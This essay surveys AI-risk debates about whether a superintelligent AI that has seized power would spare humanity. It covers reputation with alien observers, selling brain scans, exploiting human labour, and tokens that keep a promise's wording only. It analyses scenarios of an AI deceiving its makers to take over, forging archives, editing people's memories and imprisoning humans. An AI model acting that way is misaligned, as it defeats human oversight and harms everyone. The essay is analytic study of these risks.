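Humans would benefit most from observers in between, which are strong enough to be worth dealing with but cannot read the AI's mind or expect to become weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the British East India Company offered to help Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, to become Bengal's ruler. Before long, the company effectively ruled Bengal itself. An alien civilisation in Mir Jafar's position would want to know how the AI treats partners it no longer needs, and humans would be the obvious example. (Yudkowsky and Soares add that history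 also contains many rulers who rewarded foreign supporters generously.)

After taking over, the AI may have no good reputation left to protect. If it deceived its makers to take over, and observers regard that as proof of its character, sparing the survivors will not regain the observers' trust. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar was true of the European countries that broke treaties with Native Americans. Other governments already considered those countries less than perfectly trustworthy, so one more betrayal did little harm to their reputations. Humans would be safer if observers judged the AI's treatment of survivors separately from how it took over.

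The AI might also believe that it was in the last round of a repeated game, where betrayal has no later consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the Europeans this way, because the tribes they betrayed could no longer retaliate. People sometimes keep promises even then. The usual explanation is that keeping promises benefits people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that evolution could not easily produce a creature that was honest only when its reputation was at stake, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give an AI the same distaste. An AI that kept promises only for its reputation would stop once it calculated that nobody who mattered would ever find out.

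### What the witnesses could see

Rival AIs that were present during the takeover would have the best evidence of how humans were treated. They could watch with their own cameras, talk to people and keep records that the victor could not alter. The victor would find it hard to hide from them that most of humanity was in captivity, or that it had uploaded people by force. They would have more trouble recognising a steered title.

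But rivals who saw exactly how humans were treated might not mind. They might have helped with the takeover, or regard humans as outsiders not covered by the rules among AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Europeans broke treaties with foreigners of another race despite whatever penalty they expected.

Aliens who arrived millions of years later would find archives and survivors, but the AI could have altered both. Turchin suggests that an AI in a hurry to explore space could upload everyone, use humanity's atoms, and recreate the Earth later, when material is easier to obtain. If it also edited people's memories, it could show the aliens a peaceful planet whose inhabitants remembered no interruption.

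The AI would find it harder to falsify light that left the Earth during the takeover, because nothing it sent afterwards could catch up. Aliens 100 million light years away would receive that light 100 million years later. With large enough telescopes, they could see whether the oceans boiled or the Sun disappeared behind energy collectors, and so whether the Earth they eventually visited was a reconstruction. The AI could surround the planet with a screen that gave out false light, but this would hide only what happened after the screen was ready. Still, the light could show that a living planet had survived but would reveal almost nothing about whether the people there were free.

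A human society that had long been free would offer better evidence. It would have left ruins, graves, failed projects and books that contradict each other. Visitors could question thousands of people separately. They could also take some people beyond the AI's reach to see whether those people still wanted the same things without its advice, which would help to reveal a steered title.

To fake all this, the AI would have to work out in detail how free people would have lived. A simulation accurate enough to show that might itself contain people living freely, although a superintelligence might be able to work it out without one.

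Forgery would also save the AI at most a billionth of its resources, the share that a free Earth would take. If a good reputation were worth a thousandth of those resources to the AI, the expected loss from forgery would exceed even the full saving once the chance of exposure rose above one in a million.

A free Earth is therefore hard to fake, but it is weak evidence that the AI is trustworthy because leaving Earth free takes so few resources. Suppose an alien civilisation thinks that one AI in ten is decent by nature, and that 90% of the others would leave their makers free to appear decent. Finding free humans would raise its estimate that this AI is decent only from 10% to 11%, while finding that the AI had killed them would lower it to zero. Sparing humans would preserve trust in the AI but add little to it. Similarly, in the chain-store game, others learn nothing from seeing the monopolist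 fight, but its reputation is ruined if it fails to fight even once.

A pretence of this kind would still protect people. Kreps and Wilson note that a monopolist that wants to deter competitors may only need to appear better off fighting them. An AI that wanted to look decent would leave humans free if it could not fake their freedom convincingly. If it could fool visitors, it would imprison humans and make them appear free.

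The AI could give stronger evidence of its decency by giving humans a tenth of all resources, since few pretenders would give that much. Kreps and Wilson note that when players can choose from a range of actions, some models allow observers to tell the types of player apart. But the AI would have to value the reward for proving its decency more than a tenth of all resources.

### Cheating a rock

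Soares says that humans who release an AI on a guess are like a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Like CooperateBot, the rock cooperates whatever its opponent does, so an opponent that wants to do well defects.

An agent might, however, cooperate with rocks if it mostly expected to meet opponents who refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheats rocks. In the version of the dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use, two prisoners who stay silent serve two years each, and two who inform on each other serve three. If only one informs, he serves one year and the other serves four. Suppose 10% of an agent's opponents are rocks, which always stay silent, and the rest are judges, who stay silent only with someone who would do the same for them and for a rock. An agent that informs on rocks serves one year when it meets a rock and three when it meets a judge, or 2.8 years on average. An agent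 that never informs on either serves two. With these sentences, cooperating with rocks shortens the agent's average sentence if judges make up more than half of its opponents.

Soares again doubts that such judges hold enough wealth to outweigh the half of the universe that the AI would keep by cheating humans. He thinks a civilisation avoids exploitation by no longer cooperating unconditionally, and shouldn't hope that the universe is full of minds that will punish whoever exploits it.

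His argument is convincing if the AI would have to give up half the universe, but much less so if it would only have to spare the Earth. If the AI promised only to leave people free, it would gain at most about a billionth of its resources by breaking that promise. Suppose trade with aliens will one day be worth a thousandth of everything to the AI, which is far too little to make up for losing half the universe. If even one part in 100,000 of that trade depended on how the AI had treated humans, it would still lose ten billionths of everything by killing them.

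Some of the AI's trade with aliens might depend on how it treated humans, even if no alien cared about them. An alien civilisation could see nothing wrong with cheating humans and still worry that the AI would cheat it too. If it cannot rule out that the AI is much cleverer than it is, it may demand guarantees that take a lot of resources to provide, or avoid the AI altogether. To reassure such a civilisation, the AI would have to show that others are safe at its mercy, and a token that kept only to the wording of a promise would suggest that they are not.

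### Norms among powerful civilisations

So far the AI has faced each observer separately. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) considers whether powerful civilisations might share norms, as countries do. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. He thinks such a host probably exists, and that it might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the makers of simulations or gods.

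Bostrom describes several ways advanced societies could come to share norms. They might all develop similar values. If they don't, they might still agree on rules when they meet, or by predicting what the others will do. Even enemies may want the same rule, just as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop fighting.

Bostrom is writing mainly about what humans should do, and he recommends building superintelligences that will be "good cosmic citizens" and respect these norms. Some of his reasons are moral. If the people sharing your sleeping compartment on a train want the window open, you may have a duty to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. A misaligned AI might not care about such duties, but Bostrom also gives prudential reasons, which would apply to it too. A civilisation that the host can't directly control today may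 later meet a more advanced one, and could suffer for having broken the norms.

Part of Soares's objection might not hold if alien civilisations had a norm of shunning AIs that exterminated their makers. Civilisations with no interest in humans might still shun such an AI because their allies expected them to. The AI would then stand to lose more than its trade with the few aliens who cared about humans.

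However, nobody knows what the norms would require, and Bostrom leaves this open. He lists ways a host might weigh its members' wishes, such as one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of available energy, or more votes for the more powerful. Humans might keep their standing after a takeover under the first rule, but they would lose almost all of it under the others, since the AI would control the energy and the power.

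He also raises the possibility that, across many civilisations, nearly all failures to align AI produce AIs with similar goals. The host might then consist largely of AIs that overthrew their makers, and those AIs would be unlikely to adopt a rule that condemned them.

A humane norm might allow a token. Bostrom's examples of global norms include the Geneva Convention, which lets an army hold prisoners of war while the fighting lasts, as long as it feeds them and treats them decently. A cosmic equivalent might require only that the AI keep a healthy captive population. Humans also might not be popular with the host if they insisted on a large share. Bostrom warns that focusing only on human welfare may itself be objectionable, and recommends humility.

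*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a response to Bostrom, argues that his idea relies on assumptions that need better support about what would motivate advanced AIs, whether aliens are rational and want to expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike. If they do not, aliens might hold many incompatible norms or none.

An AI could take the possibility seriously without believing in it. Suppose it thinks there is a one in a million chance that it will lose 1% of its resources for failing to leave humans free. Its expected loss is ten billionths of its resources, which is ten times Greenblatt's upper estimate for a free Earth. But the AI would also have to consider norms that reward something incompatible with human freedom. Bostrom also notes that some prudential reasons for following norms depend on ignorance, so a civilisation may lose them as it learns more. An AI that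 had explored enough of the universe to be sure that nobody would enforce the norms could stop following them.

### People as goods

Aliens might want to buy humans from the AI, whatever they think of its character. Soares thinks it plausible that the AI would keep brain scans to sell to them. Kind buyers might then give the scanned people a small part of their own territory to live in. He expects humans would do the same if they built a friendly AI and came across an AI that had wiped out its makers.

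The sale would reward the AI only for keeping the scans. Since these take up a few milligrams of matter, a price of one kilogram of paperclips would make storing them worthwhile even if the chance of a sale were only one in 100,000. Making the scans might delay the AI slightly, but the AI would not have to leave the Earth intact or keep anyone alive.

Whether the people ever lived again would depend entirely on the buyer. A kind and competent buyer would revive them and let them decide what to do next. A historian might want their memories, and could search the scans without reviving anyone. Another buyer might run the same person thousands of times as an experiment. Soares counts this scenario as a disaster followed by a hope of rescue, because the AI would already have killed everyone and destroyed what humans valued in their part of the universe.

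Turchin argues that an AI that hoped to sell humans would at least not torture them, since that would ruin the trade. This is plausible if the buyers are kind. A buyer that only wanted information might not mind the torture, and the AI could sell it an unharmed copy anyway. Even a kind buyer couldn't be sure it had rescued anyone completely, because the AI can copy the data and might keep another copy of the same people or sell it to somebody worse.

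Kind buyers could give the AI a reason to treat people better by paying much more for a free population than for scans. But the AI would have chosen before they arrived, so the difference in price would influence it only if it had expected that difference when it chose. Buyers who paid generously for scans would rescue people, but they would also show any AI that anticipated them that it could still be paid after killing its makers.

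Turchin asks an AI that must kill humans to do it reversibly, and a sale is only one of the future uses he has in mind. His main argument is that an AI which is still learning may discover new uses for humans. It can kill them later if it leaves them alive now, but it can't undo their complete destruction. For example, it might want to study human history to predict what kinds of alien AI it will meet. He therefore asks it to wait as long as possible before killing anyone. He adds that matter and computation will probably be easier to obtain in the distant future, when the AI might decide to bring people back.

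However, this argument becomes a weaker reason to keep anyone alive as the scans get better. An AI with perfect scans loses no options by killing people, because it can rebuild them whenever it finds a use for them. If it never does, it has no reason to rebuild them. Turchin's request improves the worst outcome, since a stored person has some chance of another life. But an AI that cared only about keeping its options open would also scan and kill people it could easily have spared.

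### Sparing humans for their work

Rival AIs might leave humans alive because they want what humans produce. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips, gives human welfare no weight, and needs zinc, which humans own. The AI buys the zinc as long as governments can punish theft and find it worthwhile to do so. Once it is too strong for them to punish, it steals the zinc.

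It might still not take everything. If several AIs rule different areas, people can move from one to another, and an AI that robs them will have fewer people to rob next year. It can take everything now or "skim", taking less each year so that people stay. Thompson shows that it prefers to skim if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where:

- S is what it gains in a year by taking everything.
- T is what it gains each year by skimming.
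- s is what it gains each year after people have fled.
- δ (delta) is how much it values next year's gains compared with this year's.

An AI might get 10 units of zinc in the year it takes everything and 2 a year after people flee, or 6 every year if it only skims. It would then skim as long as it values next year at least half as much as this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has backups and no natural lifespan.

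In this model, humans are the observers whose opinion matters. They know how much the local AI takes from them and stay or leave accordingly, so the AI cannot satisfy them with a forged archive. But they lose this power if the AIs collude or one of them defeats the rest.

Thompson thinks even a single ruler with no rivals would limit what it took. People who lose everything they make have no reason to make more, so a patient AI would tax them instead of robbing them. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax to encourage them to produce more. If the AI had only one chance to take anything, humans could produce just enough to live on until it paid them in advance. The worst outcome in his model occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape, and the AI is impatient.

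None of this requires the AI to leave people free, since an efficient labour camp would be enough to secure their output. Thompson argues that a patient AI that enslaved people would still provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract over time. By the same logic, it would provide nothing for people too old or ill to work, unless the others worked harder knowing they would be cared for later. It might also alter people's minds to make them enjoy their work. It would keep as many people as it could profitably use, and the rest would have no protection.

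The AI might not want human labour for long. Thompson uses the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that humans could be worth keeping even if the AI was better at making zinc, because it might have better uses for its computing power, such as interstellar engineering. But the AI could build simple machines to do the work, and run them on the land and energy that people need to stay alive. Turchin suggests that humans might sort the AI's garbage, but admits that nanotechnology could surely do it more efficiently.

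Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing humans make, people could bribe it to do them less harm. After a takeover, they would have difficulty finding a bribe, because the AI could take anything they already owned. Threatening to stop producing would not help, since the AI would have no use for their products.

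## What would satisfy an AI that cares a little about humans?

An AI that cared about humans for their own sake would not need a bribe, a trading partner or an audience to spare them. It would judge its conduct by its own values and know what it had done, so it would gain nothing from using a forged archive or a staged city to fake good treatment of humans.

If a token completely satisfies the AI's concern for humans, the AI will choose the token even if it saves very few resources. If a token satisfies only half of that concern, the AI will leave people free as long as it values the other half more than the resources a token would save. What people receive therefore depends on what the AI cares about as well as how much it cares.

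### Six possible concerns

An AI could care about humans in at least six ways, each with its own cheapest sufficient act.

| What the AI wants | Cheapest act that would satisfy it | Result for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Humans exist | Keep a small breeding population in a shelter | A few live in captivity and the rest die |
| Humans express approval | Run crude simulated people who praise it | Everyone dies |
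| Humans get whatever they ask for | Grant wishes within a small budget and give no advice | Many ruin their own lives or other people's |
| Humans fare well | Keep people content as uploads on as little hardware as possible | Comfortable captivity |
| Humans direct their own lives | Leave people free, and upload only those who freely agree | Genuine fulfilment |
| Something human-like exists in its best form | Build improved beings from the same resources | Everyone dies |

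The table does not show how likely each concern is, and the one that leads to genuine fulfilment could be more likely than the other five combined.

An AI that wanted nothing for humans except that they exist would be like people who keep horses. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that horses are still around, although machines have taken over their work, because some people enjoy having them. He thinks an AI that felt the same way about humans would not kill them, provided it enjoyed them more than any puppets it could make from the material in their bodies. But owners decide where their horses live and whether they breed, and an AI could be just as fond of humans and control them in the same way.

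An AI might want approval because developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people like. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research predicted crude simulated people who praise the AI's work around the clock. These would completely satisfy an AI that wanted only praise. It would have no use for real people, who sleep, complain, change their minds and need far more resources than a program that produces praise.

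The reader puts the chance that an AI will spare people because it cares about them at about 1%. The AI's makers would have to get so much right for that concern to survive undistorted in a superintelligence that the reader would not expect a takeover. This assumes that only successful design produces kindness. Christiano had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that humans evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone designing them to be.

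*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI that gives a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares list ways this could go wrong. If the AI granted every wish without safeguards, humanity would last only until somebody wished for its destruction. If the AI separated people so that they could not kill one another, and limited the energy each wish could use, all except the most cautious would still damage their minds or lives. It could also build a small world that satisfied wishes for revenge as readily as wishes for love.

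An AI that wanted people to fare well might have an incomplete idea of a good life. In one example from the supplement, an AI has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it repeats the same best day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this, because anyone able to give an AI all the other values could probably add the missing one. An AI that measured welfare only by pleasure would be missing much more than a liking for novelty.

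Even an AI that cared about freedom might interpret it badly. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change while steering them towards its own tastes. It might count almost every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and think the AI would more likely never start caring in any such way. They think an AI could in principle want whatever people are trying to achieve, or would try to achieve if they were wiser, so that nobody has to list every human value. But they consider building one far beyond present methods.

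An AI's small concern with humans could also be hostile. One commenter asked Christiano why an AI that gave a trillionth of its resources to respecting weak creatures might not give another trillionth to enjoying its enemies' suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for humans that they would hate, but he thought spite was unlikely because he could not see how it would help an AI during training. Greenblatt guesses that if AIs take over, there is about an 8% chance that they will kill many people, or alter them so much that it amounts to killing them, because the AIs actively want to.

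### Actual cows

The main debate about which of these concerns an AI would have took place in 2023, in the comments under another of Soares's posts. Christiano objected to how confidently Soares and Yudkowsky expected a victorious AI to kill everyone. The AI he had in mind would make a trivial effort for a weak species but no large sacrifice, and he measured its kindness by the share of its resources it would use to help weak agents get what they want.

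Christiano used cows as his example. If people cared only about how cows look, they might do better with cow-shaped objects designed to be as attractive as possible. He thinks people care a little about what the actual cows want, and try not to do anything the cows would regard as crazy or perverse if they understood it. People kill cows when this helps them achieve something else, but not for an arbitrarily small gain. He estimates that humanity as a whole would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents.

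Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they are at least that kind. Christiano therefore found it odd to be 90% sure that an AI would be a million times less kind, using less than a trillionth of its resources this way. He expects minds to have many separate, messy preferences, which makes it more likely that some of them are kind. Neither evolution nor training would put much pressure on an agent to lose such a small preference.

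Generalising from one species is risky. Humans like art, but it would be foolish to conclude that AIs probably will too, since people only thought to ask about art because they like it. Christiano replied that kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it.

Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents of human history that might explain human kindness, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to predict other people. He took the list's length as a sign that kindness would rarely arise elsewhere. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion, because a trait with ten separate causes in one species should be less surprising in another. AIs also have their own causes of kindness, since they learn by imitating people and earn rewards for seeming kind. But Christiano found one of Yudkowsky's arguments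 compelling. Evolution had no time to remove human kindness after humans became intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness were a serious handicap in that training, it would eventually disappear.

The cows are better evidence for Christiano's claim about survival than for any hope of freedom. Most live on farms, and, as one commenter pointed out, people devote far more resources to eating animals than to protecting them. Their lives suggest that slight human kindness has an effect only when little else is at stake. An AI that has already won would be in roughly that position if leaving the Earth free meant giving up only a billionth of everything. But people who protect animals also confine them, breed them and decide what is good for them.

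### Fish that learn friendship

Soares conceded at the start of his reply that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used even a trillionth of its resources to satisfy the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way. But he doubted that an AI would care in the right way.

He called what Christiano was describing "pseudokindness" because he thought "kindness" had too many other associations. Pseudokindness is some concern for the preferences of weak agents that already exist, and it can take many forms. An AI could try to give people what they say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or roughly what they would want if they were wiser and knew more, which is called their coherent extrapolated volition. Soares thinks this last form is a small part of the range.

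Soares doubts that even humans would devote a millionth of their resources to pseudokindness. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish. But he would rather spend it satisfying them in a way that eventually led the fish to outgrow their present condition and learn the meaning of friendship, because that fits better with everything else he values. He expects that people who met a young alien civilisation would likewise teach it friendship instead of just granting its wishes. If it took few enough resources, people could make two copies of the civilisation, grant the wishes of one and teach friendship to the other, but he doubts they would.

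The hope that a small enough request will always succeed faces a serious problem if the AI prefers improved versions of humans to free humans. Suppose an AI has set aside a trillionth of its resources for humans. If it values a free human at 100 and an improved version at 101, it will spend the whole trillionth on improved versions. That small difference in value determines what happens to people, even though so little of the AI's resources is at stake.

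He also argues that an AI could ruin people by giving them what they wanted. Many teenagers have foolish philosophies, and some would commit themselves to these permanently if they could. In the simplest case, an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up, and the baby has no opinion about that.

Soares thought most forms of pseudokindness would end with people dead, though he was unsure whether to put his confidence above 90%.

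### Asking first

Christiano answered that when ordinary people try to help some creatures and the creatures strongly dislike the proposed help, they try something else. He accepts that some unreflective utilitarians might "help" humans in a way most humans would consider as bad as murder. But he thinks most people would ask first, learn that the beneficiaries did not want to die, and leave them alive.

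Christiano asked Soares to imagine weak but articulate aliens discussing what will happen when humans, who have no reason to kill them, arrive. One alien expects the humans to let them carry on with a trillionth of the universe. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will transform it in a way the aliens consider as bad as death. Christiano finds the second alien's certainty unreasonable, because attempts to respect others usually involve some idea of autonomy, and a helper can avoid killing them all without a complete theory of what they would want on reflection.

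An AI that asks people before helping them can therefore avoid most token outcomes without knowing what makes a human life good. Most people would object to living in a shelter, and almost everyone would object to being replaced by an improved version. This makes the right kind of concern much easier to achieve than Soares suggests. But an AI that wants praise or ideal humans has no reason to ask anybody, so Christiano's reply helps only if the AI cares about the preferences of the people who exist.

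Asking can also fail, because creatures might accept each step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen. Soares worried about this more than about creatures rejecting the help. A person might agree to feel less grief, then to prefer the AI's company, then to lose interest in old friends. After the first step, the AI would be asking someone it had already changed. To discover the problem, it would have to predict what the original person would say about the whole sequence, which is close to the extrapolation that Christiano considers unnecessary.

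Humans might not always respect a refusal either. When Greenblatt asked a similar question about aliens in 2025, a commenter described a planet of conscious beings whose ordinary morality requires them to build a superintelligence that turns everyone, including their children, into paperclips. These beings would strongly object to interference, but the commenter expects that a large faction of humanity would demand violent intervention anyway. An AI might find something about human life equally intolerable and overrule people for what it considered their own good.

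### Leaving people alone

A helper that is unsure what is good for others can leave them alone. Another participant pointed out to Soares that if he feared ruining an alien species by giving it power, he could leave the aliens as they were. The participant added that someone who cares about the aliens can care about how they would change their own minds as well as what they want now, just as Soares would want others to respect how he would change his.

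On this view, the simplest form of pseudokindness is strict non-interference. The AI would set aside enough resources for people and their surroundings, then let their history continue without intervening. It would not need to work out what humans really want, and it could not gradually persuade them to want something else.

Complete non-interference is probably impossible. The AI would at least have to keep its industry from destroying the planet and stop people from building a rival AI. Non-interference is also dangerous if the AI has already changed people's circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that uploads everyone into a simulated environment and then leaves them alone, and the first people to master the environment become its permanent dictators. People left alone on Earth would still face the ordinary dangers of human history, but with bodies and institutions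 they understand.

The exchange moved Soares "somewhat" from expecting people simply to die towards thinking that a typical unfriendly AI would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred. He thought random drives might produce preferences about existing agents often enough to give this at least a one in 1,000 chance. He also considered that an AI might confine humanity within limits and then give people more power than they were wise enough to use. In a 2025 reply to Greenblatt, he still expected other preferences to distort any weak concern for humans, and said that the people who already exist probably wouldn't be the AI's ideal.

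This was a shift from expecting death to taking token fulfilment more seriously. Soares remains much more doubtful that an AI would treat people in a way they would recognise as right.

### Would kindness survive more thought?

In the same exchange, Oliver Habryka doubted that an AI's kindness would last, even if it began in the form Christiano described. He compared it to religious people's concern for gods in the sky and spirits that made plants grow. Most people who have lost that concern do not feel they have become harsh, because they think the idea of such gods was mistaken. As an AI became more intelligent, it might come to see "existing", "weak" and "preferences" as equally confused ideas.

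Habryka thinks he himself would, more likely than not, end up giving no special consideration to beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over others who could exist instead. He expects an AI that cared about something human-like to prefer an exaggerated ideal of it. He speculates that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better suited than ours to producing internet text.

Christiano thought this amounted to a claim about what humans would decide after long reflection, and he did not believe they would lose 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Greenblatt also found that implausible. He might agree to end existing copies of himself so that the resources could do more good, but he would want to keep alive anyone who objected to dying.

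The religious comparison is weaker than it looks. Someone who stops believing in a god learns that there was nobody to care about, but a superintelligence wouldn't learn that about people. Even if it described them in terms nobody today would understand, they would still object to being killed. It would have to stop caring about their objections, which would be a change in its values rather than the correction of a factual mistake.

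Habryka's argument is stronger when applied to what it means for a person to want something. Another commenter listed several possible meanings: the person's urges at this moment, the goals they would state if asked now, what they would write after an hour's thought and a talk with friends, and the result of a long period of reflection. An AI that settled on momentary urges might copy everyone's mental state, frozen in a moment of bliss, across the universe and sincerely believe it had given people what they wanted.

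### A billionth or a trillionth

Soares granted that saying everyone would die might mislead people if it left out that an AI might store their brain states and run them later. He had usually left this out because most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them, and would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies, even if a recording of their brain later ran in an alien zoo. Christiano replied that the distinction matters for an AI that would use a trillionth of its resources on humans. If it would use a billionth, he does not think people have to die at all.

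These two amounts roughly match Greenblatt's later estimates for uploads and a free Earth. With a billionth to use, the AI can work around the Earth and let human society continue. If it had only a trillionth, it would have to move or scan everyone before its industry made the planet uninhabitable, and then decide where and how they would live. The form of its concern therefore matters most when the amount is smallest, since it then has to decide more on people's behalf.

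In the 2025 discussion, Greenblatt argued that uploading people and keeping them physically alive in shelters might not differ much in the resources they require. He guessed that shelters would take between one and a thousand times as many resources as uploading. The AI could expand at full speed until it could build the shelters, pause while it gathered everyone, and then continue. It would need a similar pause to scan people. Later it could give the survivors an entire star and lose far less than it had lost during the pause.

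If he is right, even a mild objection to uploading people against their will could be enough for an AI to keep their bodies alive, though they would still be living in shelters on a ruined planet. Greenblatt thought that preserving the Earth as well would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. At Ord's rate, that delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of the resources it could otherwise reach.

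People would disagree about whether they would rather be uploaded or live in a physical shelter. One commenter expects many religious people to fear being uploaded and traded to aliens more than death, while others would choose a comfortable upload over a bare shelter. To respect both preferences, an AI would have to ask each person and keep the physical option open for anyone who wanted it.

### Seventy-seven dollars

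Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) argues against the hope that an AI would leave the Earth alone simply because everything else is so much larger. An AI that enclosed the Sun in energy collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but the sum being small is not enough to make him do it.

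Yudkowsky adds that even if Arnault gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more things than that he could pay for. If an AI did care about humans, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on 100 watts, so the whole population needs 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

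Commenters objected that Arnault was a poor example because he has given around $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for good causes would have been right. Others answered that he chose the causes himself, including the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, which doesn't help a stranger who wants $77. Both observations support the view that what someone cares about matters more than their wealth. But humans have an advantage over the stranger because they already exist, so a victorious AI has to do something about them, and they would be asking to keep what they have rather than asking for a gift.

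The post refutes the argument from the size of the Solar System but, as one commenter complained, does not address Christiano's argument. Yudkowsky says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and Christiano claims that an AI might slightly want to spare humans.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also gave two reasons why a slight desire to spare humans might not be enough. First, an AI might be willing to pay only $1 for a person's survival. That would be enough on an intact planet, where air and warmth are free, but not once the AI's industry had taken the Earth apart and a breathable atmosphere had become complicated and expensive to provide. Second, an AI might want more happy humans when nothing else is at stake, but not want them more than the alternatives. Such an AI could fill the world with chips that imitate the part of the human brain it likes best.

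Another commenter wrote a speech in which an imaginary far-future AI says it prefers simulations to the real Earth because they use much less energy and it can return the humans in them to a scientifically interesting date, such as 1999. An AI that cared about humans out of curiosity would lose nothing by keeping simulations instead of the real Earth.

Others wondered whether humans could be anything but pets. An AI that wanted people to control their own property would face the problem humans would have in giving dogs property rights. Nobody could tell whether a dog had understood a sale, and cleverer traders would soon own everything. A commenter suggested that the AI could give people a regular income so that no loss was permanent, but it would then have to decide which uses of the money to forbid. Someone else replied that it is better to be a happy pet than to be dead. That is true for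 most people, which is a reason to expect that they would accept captivity if the AI consulted them after a takeover and offered nothing better.

### A slight concern or a slight share?

Much of this debate assumes that an AI that cares slightly about humans will give them a small share of its resources. A commenter replying to Greenblatt in 2025 called that a fallacy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples, unless they like variety. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living Earth to a dead one and still sacrifice it for a single extra galaxy, because a galaxy contains about 100 billion stars.

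The reader who predicted the praising simulations also describes a kinder AI, which assigns −1 to killing one person, +10 to giving humans a star and +1,000 to using a star for its own purposes. This AI would never give humans a star, because it would always prefer to use the star itself. The reader expects it to delay its expansion to avoid killing eight billion people, but those lives are worth only eight million stars to it, and at Ord's rate it would lose that many in about a quarter of an hour. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person's life at more than three stars, over 3,000 times as much as in the example.

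Greenblatt answered that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for humans even after learning how much it had. He thinks people often care in this way. Even fairly utilitarian people, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources when sparing them would mean giving up so little. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how the universe's matter ended up would have no reason to favour humans, who happened to be using some of it first.

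The commenter agreed that people and parliaments sometimes work like this, because each faction can insist on a share. But the commenter saw no reason to expect it of an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever behaviour succeeds. A model's quick answers might not reveal the difference, but a plan of many steps to preserve the Earth would give it many chances to abandon the plan. An AI with a 90% chance of keeping to the plan at each step would complete 50 steps only about once in 200 attempts.

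Small preferences for other uses of the Earth might also matter. The same commenter mentions an AI that wants to maximise the planet's economy, its beauty or the number of law-abiding inhabitants, or to create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Greenblatt replied that such an AI could still keep humans alive with few resources, though they would lose their home.

Good behaviour by present models is weak evidence about which kind of caring a later AI would have. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and that nobody should expect it to hand over a respectable part of the universe as a nice person would. It may behave well because people satisfy its preferences well enough today, when it has few alternatives. Once it could rearrange the world, something else might satisfy those preferences better.

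## Would stating the terms in advance rule out a token?

A judge might reward the wrong thing because nobody told it what humans would count as being spared. People could try to prevent this by publishing their terms now. Suppose they published two demands, "leave the humans on Earth free" and "give humans a tenth of the galaxies".

An AI could meet the wording of either demand without fulfilling its purpose. The first demand doesn't specify which humans it covers, so an AI that killed most people and left the rest alone would have met it. The AI could also alter everyone's mind and then let them do whatever they now wanted. If it moved everyone to a prison in space, there would be no humans left on Earth to free.

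The second demand doesn't include freedom. The AI could kill everyone except one prisoner and sign over two billion galaxies to her, a tenth of the 20 billion that Ord counts as reachable. It could also pick galaxies that humans would never reach. The farthest tenth lie in the outermost 3.5% of the reachable distance, so if human ships could travel only 96% as far as the AI's, they could not get to any of them.

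| Token | "Leave the humans on Earth free" | "Give humans a tenth of the galaxies" |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scans | Passes if nobody is left on Earth | Passes if the AI holds the galaxies in trust for people it never revives |
| Cheap uploads | Passes if an upload running on Earth counts as a free human | Passes if an upload counts as a human |
| A captive population | Fails, unless the prison is somewhere else | Passes |
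| Altered or imitation humans | Passes if they count as human | Passes if they count as human |
| A steered title | Passes, since nobody forces the owners to take the AI's advice | Passes |

### What is a diamond?

Soares doubts that more careful wording would help, because an English phrase may not correspond to anything in an alien mind. He imagines someone who has locked up an AI and who, unrealistically, can't be tricked and can tell whether the AI will keep a bargain. For simplicity, this person wants only diamonds, and offers to release the AI if it will turn half the universe into them. When the AI asks what that means, the person explains that a diamond is carbon atoms, each bound to four others in a tetrahedral pattern. The AI answers that this still leaves a lot unspecified, and that if it has to guess, it may make something the person finds almost worthless.

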